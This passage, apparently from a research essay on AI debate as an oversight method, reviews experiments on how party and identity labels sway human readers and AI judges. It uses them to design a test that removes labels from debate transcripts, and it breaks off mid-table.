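Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, found a similar pattern with real politicians. They compared the effects of immigration speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump with those of an actor's recordings of the same speeches. The politicians' versions changed people's beliefs more than the actor's only when a leader gave people in his own party a message they hadn't expected. In an earlier version, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2022) noted that this is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, since a statement everyone expected gives people little new information, even when it comes from a source they trust.

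Party labels also look weaker when readers have more information. In the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) describes two experiments on 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, who weren't selected for strong views. They read a news article about a health care bill with 16 paragraphs, ten of which explained what the bill would do. In the first experiment, the bill would either extend or cut Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, for nearly 100,000 people in Wisconsin. Some readers learned that Democratic legislators supported the bill and Republicans opposed it, some learned the reverse, and some saw no party names.

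This time the policy mattered more. Bullock expresses each effect as a share of the whole attitude scale, so that a move from one end to the other would be 100%:

| Experiments | Effect of changing the policy | Effect of reversing the party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Bullock | 21–28% | 9–11% |

The two sets of results may be compatible. Cohen's students were committed partisans who read a paragraph or two about the policy, while Bullock's readers were a broader group who read a long explanation. More recent work also suggests that the explanation is the important part. *Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) describes a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. A debate gives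 the judge a good deal of information, which should reduce the influence of the speaker's identity.

Two older experiments in Bullock's survey of the field are less encouraging, because they involved a choice between rivals, as a debate does. Riggle and colleagues (1992) found that when students read about a single political candidate, changing the candidate's voting record moved approval by 23% of the scale and changing the party moved it by 3%. When students read about two competing candidates, the records moved approval by only 1–2% and the parties by 10%. Rahn (1993) found that candidates' stands on issues moved attitudes by 11–14% when readers didn't know the parties, and by 1–6% when they did. Perhaps people rely more on party when they have to compare two sides point by point. But the candidates' policies took up only a line or a few sentences each, so these readers had far less information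 than a debate judge would.

Bullock's articles also show why swapping a label is easier than removing one. One version identifies an opponent of the Medicaid expansion as "R-Milwaukee", a Republican legislator, and another identifies him as "D-Milwaukee", with the rest of the sentence unchanged. A legislator without a party would look odd, so the version without party names attributes the same words to the chair of a nonprofit group. That version therefore changes the kind of speaker as well as removing the party label. Anyone who removes identity cues from a debate transcript will run into the same difficulty.

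### Adding a cue or discounting the argument

A party cue can change someone's mind in two ways. The person might treat their party leader's support as one more consideration while giving the arguments as much weight as before. Or they might discount the arguments because their leader disagrees. Discounting is the greater worry for AI debate, which relies on judges responding to arguments.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden and belonged to the matching party. The survey covered 24 issues, including the estate tax, the death penalty and assisted suicide, and each person answered questions on five of them. The researchers had 48 persuasive messages,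 each of which gave arguments and evidence against the position of the reader's own leader. For each issue, a participant saw one of four things:

- the leader's position
- a message against that position
- both
- neither

In one example, some Trump voters read that the CIA had concluded that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. Participants then rated their agreement with a policy on a seven-point scale.

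All four groups are necessary. Let "cue" be 1 if the person saw the leader's position and 0 otherwise, and let "message" work the same way. The average attitude in each group is then

> attitude = a + b × cue + c × message + d × (cue × message)

Here a is the attitude of people who saw neither the leader's position nor the message, b is the effect of the leader's position, and c is the effect of the message. The term d is how much the leader's position changes the effect of the message. If people simply add the two effects together, d is zero. If the leader's position makes them discount the message, d partly cancels c.

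In this invented example, a higher number means more agreement with the leader, and 4 is the midpoint:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 4.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| Cue, added to the evidence | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Cue, evidence discounted | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

The real results looked like the middle row. Tappin and colleagues found that leaders' positions moved attitudes, often more than the messages did. But the messages worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on people who didn't know. This held across issues, demographic groups and kinds of cue. Two of the researchers write in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that they had expected the opposite.

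Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, and the conclusions held in several further tests. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show that the same thing would happen with other messages, or with leaders other than Trump and Biden.

A judge can reason well about the arguments and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow them. In the column with the message in the invented example, the average person is at 3.7 without the cue and leans against the leader's position. With the cue, the same person is at 4.5 and leans in favour, even though they gave the argument its full weight. A judge who had to pick one winner would have changed sides.

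The re-judging test has only that one column, because every transcript contains the arguments. It compares 3.7 with either 4.5 or 4.9, and there is a gap either way. To find out whether judges are discounting arguments, an experimenter would also have to vary the arguments, for example by deleting a debater's best argument from some copies of the original transcript and some copies of the cleaned one. If the deletion lowers the debater's score by ten points in the cleaned version but only two in the original, the identity cues were making judges less responsive to arguments.

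Like most experiments on party influence, this one can't separate loyalty from reasonable trust. MIT's press release *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) attributes the cues' influence to the useful information in them rather than to blind loyalty. But a voter who blindly gave every Trump position an extra 0.8 points, and otherwise read the messages fairly, would produce exactly the middle row of the table. Tappin and colleagues did show that loyalty, if that is what it was, didn't distort how people read the other side's case. Even that result may depend on the setting, because participants saw their leader's position without the reasons and talking points that usually come with it in partisan media and that one side supplies in a debate.

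### When the cue is about the speaker

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, got a result that seems to contradict this. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that mainstream economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view and make nothing up.

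Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no information about bias. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Of the rest, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. For half of these people, the researchers strengthened the warning with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

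| Information before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The general warning had no measurable effect. Among people who saw no warning, 34.4% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. That group also wrote more and argued back more, but wasn't noticeably more dismissive.

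A party cue probably weakened arguments here, but not in the survey by Tappin and colleagues, because the cues were about different people. When Trump voters learned that Trump supported waterboarding, they learned nothing about who had written the paragraph against it, so they had no new reason to doubt the paragraph. A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party, by contrast, is about the speaker. Even a perfectly fair reader should give less weight to a convincing case if the speaker would have produced it whether or not its conclusion was true.

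So the two experiments don't conflict, though it is less clear that DiGiuseppe and Robison's readers were being fair. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute the extra arguing to motivated reasoning, in which people defend their own side against an opponent. That may be right, but people who have just learned that a source is biased also have a good reason to question it harder. The general warning's lack of effect fits the motivated reasoning explanation, since readers who cared only about reliability might be expected to react to any warning of bias. But readers can't tell which claims to doubt from a warning that doesn't give the direction of the bias. And people with strong party loyalties, or a strong dislike of the other party, didn't react significantly more than anyone else, which is odd if loyalty drove the result.

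The design also has no group that read the warning and then gave their opinion without talking to ChatGPT, so the researchers can't completely separate discounting from a general shift against whatever the other party seems to want. ChatGPT also responded to what people wrote, so those who argued back read different arguments. Judges could influence a debate transcript in the same way if they can question the debaters, as they could in the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, but not if they read a finished transcript.

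Debate transcripts can contain both kinds of cue. In "As Republican senators keep pointing out", the label describes other people who hold the position, much like Trump's view of waterboarding. Calling the debater "the Republican side's AI" would be closer to the warning about ChatGPT, and more likely to make the party's opponents discount everything the debater says. If there are enough judges, researchers should therefore remove labels on debaters in one version of the transcript and labels on the people they cite in another.

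A speaker's party doesn't affect everything, however. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the Success and Failure of Online Political Debate*, asked people to write down their opinion on a political issue that they cared about. A language model then wrote a counterargument to each opinion. The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* gives the details: 3,303 people in the United States and Britain took part in the summer of 2023, and the model was GPT-4. The researchers randomly varied four features of the counterargument:

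- whether it relied on evidence or emotion
- whether it was respectful
- whether it was open to compromise
- whether it came from a supporter of the reader's party, a supporter of another party or someone with no party

*The key to better online debate*, from King's College London, defines a high-quality reply as one that gives reasons and avoids toxic language and partisan attacks. Evidence, respect and openness to compromise together roughly doubled the chance of getting such a reply. The arguer's political party made no detectable difference.

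A polite and well-reasoned reply can still come from someone who hasn't changed their mind at all. The University of Copenhagen (2025) pointed out that a better tone doesn't necessarily change people's attitudes, and the researchers found no evidence that it did here. The result is also compatible with the extra arguing in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, because a person can object more often without being rude. It does suggest that tone can matter more than party for how people engage with an argument. If a rewriter removes a party label and accidentally makes the speaker more courteous, the change in tone may therefore have a larger effect than the missing label.

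### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Survey participants have little reason to get the answer right. Peer reviewers are better placed to do so because they are experts, have the whole text, and are there to find its faults. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's name still influences reviewers.

The manuscript was a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. The experimenters invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. A famous name might also affect who agrees to review, so the main comparison used people who had agreed before they saw any author's name.

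| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Little-known researcher | 65% |

Since both men had written the paper, reviewers couldn't learn from the name which version was better. This is close to the coin toss between two signatures described earlier, except that the reviewers didn't know about it. They may have reasoned that a laureate had probably checked the parts they couldn't check themselves, and to that extent the name was evidence. But it is hard to believe this justifies a 42-point difference when reviewers can read the entire paper.

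Removing the laureate's name raised the rejection rate by 25 points, and removing the novice's name lowered it by 17. These opposite effects nearly cancel in the average, as with the left-leaning and right-leaning judges earlier. If half of the named manuscripts had carried the laureate's name and half the novice's, the average rejection rate with names would have been 44%, compared with 48% without.

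Academic fame differs from political loyalty, but the result is still a reason not to rely too much on Bullock's finding that people with plenty of information pay less attention to labels, because these reviewers had all the information available. A debate judge, who by design knows less than the debaters, has more reason to rely on a name than these reviewers did.

### Anonymous résumés

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates a trial in which the French public employment service removed names and other identifying details from some candidates' résumés. Firms with a vacancy could choose whether to take part. The service then randomly assigned participating firms to receive either ordinary or anonymous résumés. The researchers compared candidates from immigrant backgrounds or deprived neighbourhoods, whom they call minority candidates,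 with all other candidates.

| Chance of an interview | Ordinary résumés | Anonymous résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

Anonymous résumés hurt the minority candidates they were supposed to protect. These candidates were only slightly less likely than others to get an interview when employers saw ordinary résumés, but less than a third as likely when names were removed.

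Behaghel and colleagues' explanation is that recruiters can use a name to interpret the rest of a résumé. A period of unemployment or a lack of experience normally counts against a candidate. A recruiter who can see from the name that the candidate probably comes from an immigrant family may suspect that they have been treated unfairly in the labour market, and so hold these weaknesses against them less. When the name is removed, the recruiter still sees the weaknesses but no longer has this reason to excuse them.

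The same thing could happen to a debate transcript. Suppose one side in the estate tax debate quotes a farmers' association whose members "had to sell forty acres to pay the bill". A judge who knows the source may accept this as first-hand testimony and not expect statistics. In the cleaned transcript, the source becomes "one group", and the judge may reasonably dismiss the remark as an anecdote. The side that quoted the farmers then loses verdicts when the labels are removed. This looks like favouritism towards farmers in the original verdicts, although the judge may only have understood the evidence better with the source named.

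The re-judging test is much more like the French trial than Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment, because it takes cues out of the text they came with. Bertrand and Mullainathan invented the résumés and assigned the names at random, so they measured how employers react to a name when everything else is equal. The French résumés belonged to real people, and their names were connected with the lives described, so hiding them measured what happens when employers lose context that goes with the rest of the document.

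The French results also depended on which firms took part. Behaghel and colleagues found that firms already relatively favourable to minority candidates were more likely to volunteer. Anonymity could hardly have harmed these candidates at a firm that rejected every application with a foreign name. Volunteers for an experiment on political fairness may be unusual in a similar way. If they already try to make allowances for the other party, removing the labels will prevent this, and the experimenter will learn little about judges who never make such allowances.

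## Experiments that change or hide the source with AI judges

AI judges make this kind of experiment much easier to run because an experimenter can show a language model the same text under ten different names in ten separate conversations.

The experimenter has to assign the names, because in real debates a speaker's politics tends to correlate with the topic and the argument. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* had this problem with messages from Debate.org, where left-wing users made up 42.1% of the sample and radical-right users only 2.7%. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with artificial users, whose politics and position they could vary independently.

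### One statement under ten labels

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 from Elon Musk's company xAI, and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, health care systems and the war in Gaza, setting out what it considered the right position. That produced 4,800 statements. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 and gave a brief reason. They did this under ten conditions:

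- no author
- "a person"
- a person from China, from France or from the United States (three conditions)
- an unnamed language model
- each of the four models, with its country (four conditions)

Four models rated each of 4,800 statements ten times, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the models saw no author, average agreement was mostly above 90%, which is not very surprising, since they were rating positions that they or similar models had just called right. Because ratings had little room to rise, the experiment was much better at detecting labels that lowered agreement than labels that raised it.

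The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by an average of 6.2 percentage points compared with when no author was named. On the three international politics topics, they fell by 24.4 points. Grok 2's fell by 14.2 points on those topics and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5, which could be due to chance.

That looks like prejudice against Chinese people, but the most extreme individual ratings suggest something odder:

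| Statement | Judge | Agreement when written by "a person" | Agreement under a national label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is an independent state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Support for Ukraine, condemnation of Russia | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| The media should be free of government control | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Health care should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

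When the Taiwan statement was attributed to "a person", DeepSeek's explanation was about how well the argument held together. DeepSeek gave the same words a zero when the author was labeled Chinese, on the grounds that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The prompt had asked whether DeepSeek agreed with the statement, but with the label attached, DeepSeek in effect judged whether the supposed author ought to agree with it. Grok 2 did the same with a statement supporting public health care that was attributed to an American.

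Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as sharing their government's views, and then judge the statement from that point of view. They add that training models to be politically cautious might have the same result. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements on Gaza under a Chinese label (1.2 points) and slightly less under an American one (1.5 points), which their explanation accounts for better than simple dislike does.

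This kind of effect is hard to classify when the verdict gap is split into an identity effect and an evidence effect. It isn't an evidence effect, because an author's nationality shouldn't move a reasonable judge from 85% agreement to none. But it isn't favouritism towards a group in the usual sense either, because the penalty depends on what the supposed group member has said.

Labels with almost no information also had some effect. Compared with naming no author, the label "a person" slightly lowered agreement in three of the models and raised o3-mini's by 0.7 points. So an AI judge may also respond to a source as vague as "some senators".

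*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, an article from the researchers' university, the University of Zurich (UZH), advises people to have AI evaluate a text twice, once with the source named and once without. This is the simplest form of the re-judging test, and it works well when the source is a phrase in the prompt that anyone can delete.

### When the source doesn't fit the argument

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a newer test designed to separate a general dislike of a source from a reaction to the match between source and argument. Models rated the strength of six fixed arguments about AI policy, German public debt and Swiss nuclear energy, each under the names of different organisations and each in a separate request. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, which rated two arguments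 under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and the College Republicans, a conservative student group:

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

If GPT-6 Sol simply marked CODEPINK down, the two differences would be equal. If one argument were just better than the other, both organisations' ratings would rise together and the differences would still be equal. What neither explanation can produce is a difference between the differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

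> −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301

So the name's effect depended on the text it was attached to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed interactions between name and text larger than 0.05, while the older GPT-4o stayed below that level on every pair tested. The problem evidently persists in newer models, although the test covered too few arguments to show that it is worse in them.

The test had no version without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating of the security argument or the College Republicans' name raised it. This means it can't show the effect of removing a label. Loi also found that a poor fit between source and position can't be the only cause, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two organisations on the same side of the German debt question differently.

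A mismatch between an argument and its named source can raise the argument's rating as well as lower it. In earlier exploratory runs, Loi had Claude Sonnet 4 rate arguments about Germany's debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. An argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 without a name to 0.60 under the name of a Social Democrat, because it seemed inconsistent with her party's usual view. An argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. The model's reasoning was that the case must be strong if it had persuaded someone like him.

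Lindner's extra credit is reasonable if the attribution is true. People who speak against their own side usually face some backlash, so their statement is better evidence than a predictable one. Debaters therefore like to quote the other side's admissions, for example "even Republican senators admit that few farms owe this tax". A careful judge would give this more weight than the same remark from a Democrat. An AI judge that marks arguments down when the source doesn't fit the position would give it less, and removing the label would help the debater who used it. An experimenter who saw only the verdicts might mistakenly conclude that the judge was biased against Republicans.

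Loi recommends separating three questions: whether the source would plausibly have made the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. Experimenters could ask an AI judge each one separately. If removing a label changes both the answer about plausibility and the verdict, the judge has probably confused the two.

Loi's exploratory runs also show why each transcript needs a fresh conversation. In most of them, the model rated one argument under several names in a row, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. In two such runs, the ratings of an argument against AI regulation varied by 0.25 and 0.30. In another run with the same model and argument, the auditing program removed earlier answers before each new request, and the ratings varied by only 0.03. Three runs are weak evidence, but when the conversation includes earlier ratings and shows that only the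 name has changed, the model may well respond as if the name is supposed to matter.

### Party labels on Austrian manifestos

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) tested party labels on human readers, using a method that others could later repeat with language models. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. They removed party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language, which in German can hint at a left-wing author. Then they randomly inserted one of four party names or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for…" or "We Social Democrats stand for…". Ten people classified each statement's stance on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear.

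Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) the same 200 statements and the same instructions. Each model classified every statement under all five conditions, in separate conversations. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times and used each model's most common answer.

The figures below show how much each label changed the classification compared with no label. They are in log-odds, so 0 means no effect, and a positive figure means the label made readers see the statement as friendlier to immigration.

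| Party label | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

The Green label multiplied the odds of a more positive classification by about 3 for people and about 11 for the models. People responded only to the labels of the two parties at the extremes, while the models responded to all four party labels.

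Both columns come from calculations that allow for differences between the statements. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also give results that ignore those differences, in which the models' figures are only 0.56 for the Greens and −0.72 for the Freedom Party. Someone who compared these with the human column would conclude that the models were *less* sensitive to party than people. The figures are smaller because the calculation treats differences between the statements as random noise, and log-odds shrink as noise grows.

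Percentages can mislead in the same way. For a typical statement, which could easily be classified either way, the Green label raised the chance of a positive classification by 22 points for people and 46 points for the models. Averaged over all the statements, the models' figure is only about 14 points, because many statements are plainly for or against immigration whoever wrote them. That average shouldn't be compared with the 22 points for people, which applies to a typical statement.

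Even the like-for-like comparison probably overstates the difference. Taking the most common of a model's ten answers removes much of its randomness, while ten people differ slightly on what "positive" means. Log-odds measure an effect relative to the noise around it, so a more consistent judge will seem more sensitive to labels even if it relies on them no more than other judges do.

A larger effect isn't necessarily a larger bias, either. The coders had to decide what a statement meant, and a party name is good evidence of its meaning, as it was with "fair to families". Deciding which side should win a debate is a different task, which this experiment didn't test.

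All four models are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Loi's results suggest that recent models still respond to political names, but those results concern an argument's strength, not its meaning.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

If AI judges responded to party labels as people do, experimenters could run the re-judging test on thousands of debates without recruiting anyone. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave ten models the materials from four political experiments on people, including the one by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus in which party labels overrode the stronger argument. They then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support for a policy had the same effect on each model's support.

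The models mostly did not rank the conditions as people did. On a scale where 1 means that people and the model ranked the conditions identically and 0 means no relation, the results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. In the Druckman experiment, the best of the four models with enough usable answers scored 0.31.

This may be because the models had no party. Many of the human results came from people siding with their own party, and the prompts didn't assign the models one. Because most models lean left, Pate and colleagues compared them with Democratic participants where they could, but leaning left isn't the same as belonging to a party. An AI judge's verdict gap can help decide whether to trust that judge, but it is a poor predictor of what Republican and Democratic judges would do.

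### Hiding who gave which answer

The experiments described so far used single statements or short arguments. *When Identity Skews Debate*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, is the closest existing work to the re-judging test, because it removes labels from real exchanges between AI agents and measures how their decisions change. Unlike in the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, no agent is assigned a side and there is no separate judge. Several copies of one model answer a question, then each copy reads its own answer and another copy's and answers again. The normal prompt labels the two answers as the agent's own and its peer's, and the anonymous version leaves those labels out.

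The measurements use only cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. *Conformity* is how often the agent then switched to the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is how often it kept its own. The difference between them is

> Δ = conformity − obstinacy

A positive Δ means that agents follow their peers more than themselves. Some of that could be reasonable, since an agent that was unsure of its answer may find the other one more convincing. Choi, Zhu and Li therefore model an agent as having some confidence in each possible answer, and adding to it whenever it sees somebody give that answer. In their model,

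> Δ = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total

where a_peer and a_self are the agent's earlier confidence in the two answers, w_peer and w_self are the extra weight it gives an answer for being its peer's or its own, and "total" is all its confidence added together. Without labels, the agent can't tell whose answer is whose, so the two weights must be equal and their difference disappears. Subtraction then isolates the effect of the labels, which they call the identity bias coefficient:

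> identity bias coefficient = Δ with labels − Δ without labels

The most striking result came from Qwen-32B on medical questions. With labels, agents switched to the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%, a difference (Δ) of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, so Δ was 0.024. The coefficient is the first Δ minus the second, 0.584. Across five models and four sets of questions, it was positive in 18 of 20 cases, so agents mostly gave too much weight to their peers.

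In the terms of the re-judging test, the coefficient is a gap between labelled and unlabelled versions, and Choi, Zhu and Li have good reason to count all of it as bias. Every agent is a copy of the same model, so a peer's answer is on average as reliable as the agent's own. The label "peer" is therefore no evidence of quality, and the evidence effect should be close to zero. The same reasoning doesn't apply to political labels, which may carry some evidence of quality.

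The same reasoning predicts that Δ without labels should average zero, since neither copy is more likely to have the better answer. It often came close, but not always:

| Model and questions | Δ with labels | Δ without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, medicine | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Llama-8B, medicine | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | −0.302 | −0.157 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, school mathematics | 0.190 | 0.111 |

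With the labels removed, Llama-8B went from following its peer to favouring its own answer by about as much. Something other than the labels must be causing the bias that remains. It could be chance, the order of the answers in the prompt, or some clue to which answer was the agent's own. The same cause may also affect the labelled version, and subtracting one result from the other removes its effect only if it is equal in both. Anyone who measures a verdict gap makes the same assumption, usually without a condition where the bias should in theory be zero to check it against.

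Removing the labels also prevented some helpful switches. A switch is harmful when an agent abandons the right answer for a peer's wrong one, and helpful when it does the reverse. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, anonymity cut the rate of harmful switches by 64.3% and the rate of helpful ones by 14.9%. That is a good result overall, but the experimenters could tell only because the medical questions have correct answers. In a debate about inheritance tax, they could see that judges changed their minds less often, but not whether the prevented changes were harmful or helpful.

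### Why political language is harder to remove

Choi, Zhu and Li had put the labels into the prompt themselves, so they could remove every one without changing the wording of any answer. This leaves almost no room for rewrite error. The copies also write alike, and an answer such as "option B" gives no hint of who chose it, so little is left to reveal which answer was whose once the labels are gone.

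Little of this applies to a political debate. Its source labels are in the debaters' sentences, and partisan markers and in-group language appear throughout the argument. People can disagree about what counts as a partisan marker or in-group language. The position a speaker argues for can also reveal their side, but it has to stay in the transcript.

The Austrian manifestos fall somewhere in between. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had to remove more than party names, but they worked with single sentences and could then add a random name, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés.

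### When a judge hardly uses the debate

A judge that ignores the transcript will look fair, because it will give the same verdict on the original and the cleaned version. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this is a real danger with AI judges.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. Each model first voted alone, then read the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning, all without names, and voted again. On the 291 pieces of code with usable votes throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%.

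To find out whether arguments had caused the agreement, Shu repeated the second vote with parts of the debate missing. These are the results for the 280 pieces of code with usable votes in every version:

| What judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| (First vote) | 43% | |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% | 69% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 84% | 80% |
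| The real verdicts without reasoning | 90% | 92% |
| The real verdicts with reasoning | 94% | 100% |

Most of the apparent persuasion occurred when the judges saw verdicts without any reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points. The excerpts were at most 400 characters long, so better or longer arguments might have had a larger effect. Unanimity also doesn't show that a verdict is right, and a debate could in principle improve verdicts without making judges agree.

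If an experimenter shows an AI judge the original transcript and then asks it to reconsider using the cleaned one, many verdicts may change simply because of the request. This is the biggest concern with the re-judging test. The instructions for the two versions should be identical, and neither should mention that another version exists.

AI judges also shouldn't confer before they vote. When Shu's judges changed their verdicts after seeing the others', 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority. If seven judges discussed the estate tax debate after a label had swayed two of them, those two might switch to the majority's verdict, which would hide the label's effect, or they might persuade the other five.

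In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed part of the debate instead. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five combinations of models. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals for those three, leaving only the opening statements, 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same.

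These judges used the debate, but mostly the critic's opening statement, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement. If the identity cues in a political debate were mostly in the rebuttals, removing them could hardly change such a judge's verdict. The effect would be small because of where the cues were, and the same judge might react strongly to a party name in the first sentence.

The other two combinations raise a different concern. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. A judge like that seems more likely to rely on who is speaking, though the experiment had no political labels to test this. Code and logic also have answers that a judge can check alone, so judges may depend more on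 the debaters when the question is about values.

An experimenter can test how much a judge relies on the arguments by deleting them all and showing it only the two positions. If it picks the same winners as it does from the complete transcripts, then finding no gap between its verdicts with and without identity cues is weak evidence that it is fair. Repeating the test with only the rebuttals deleted is also worthwhile, as is recording where the cues appear in each transcript.

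Verdicts can also be too coarse to show an effect. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) compared a model's reactions to identical text attributed to itself and to another source. The model rated the text about 0.10 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to itself. But when the model's earlier answer was wrong and the text corrected it, the model accepted the correction every time under either label. The corrections may have been too obvious for the label to matter. Asking an AI judge for a score as well as a winner would help detect small effects like this one, which might decide a closer debate.

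Missing verdicts can also distort the results. After the first round of debate, Shu had to drop 277 of the 600 pieces of code because at least one judge's reply contained no readable verdict. Of the dropped pieces, 31.1% had originally split the judges four to three, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. A single model was involved in 256 of the 277 cases, but the exclusions still removed many of the hardest cases from the results. Pate and colleagues found that models sometimes declined to give a political opinion, and that the information in the prompt may affect how often. If an AI judge refuses more often when party names are present, the original and cleaned verdicts will come from different sets of debates, and that difference alone could account for the gap between them. The experimenter should compare only debates with a verdict on both versions, and report how many refusals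 each version produced.

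## Experiments that change the wording without naming a side

Deleting every source label from a debate still leaves partisan markers and in-group language. Most experiments on speakers can't show how much these matter, because they keep the words fixed and change the name. To measure their effect, researchers have to keep the speaker anonymous and change the wording.

### Party language without the party's name

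In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write short political messages with the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or Republican, using arguments that such a person would find persuasive. They also told it not to reveal the party openly, including by using the words "liberal" or "conservative".

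The messages argued for or against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat and as a Republican on both sides of each issue, so some readers saw a Democrat's case for deportation. It also wrote messages without taking either role, and eight professional political consultants wrote messages of similar length.

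The 4,955 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read one message on each issue, rated their support for the claim and guessed the writer's party.

The main comparison was between messages in the language of the reader's own party and messages in the language of the other party. On a 100-point scale, matching the reader's party added 1.7 points for messages that supported the claims and 0.6 points for messages that opposed them. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The results for single positions were less even:

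| Position argued | Points gained by matching the reader's party |
|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.3 |
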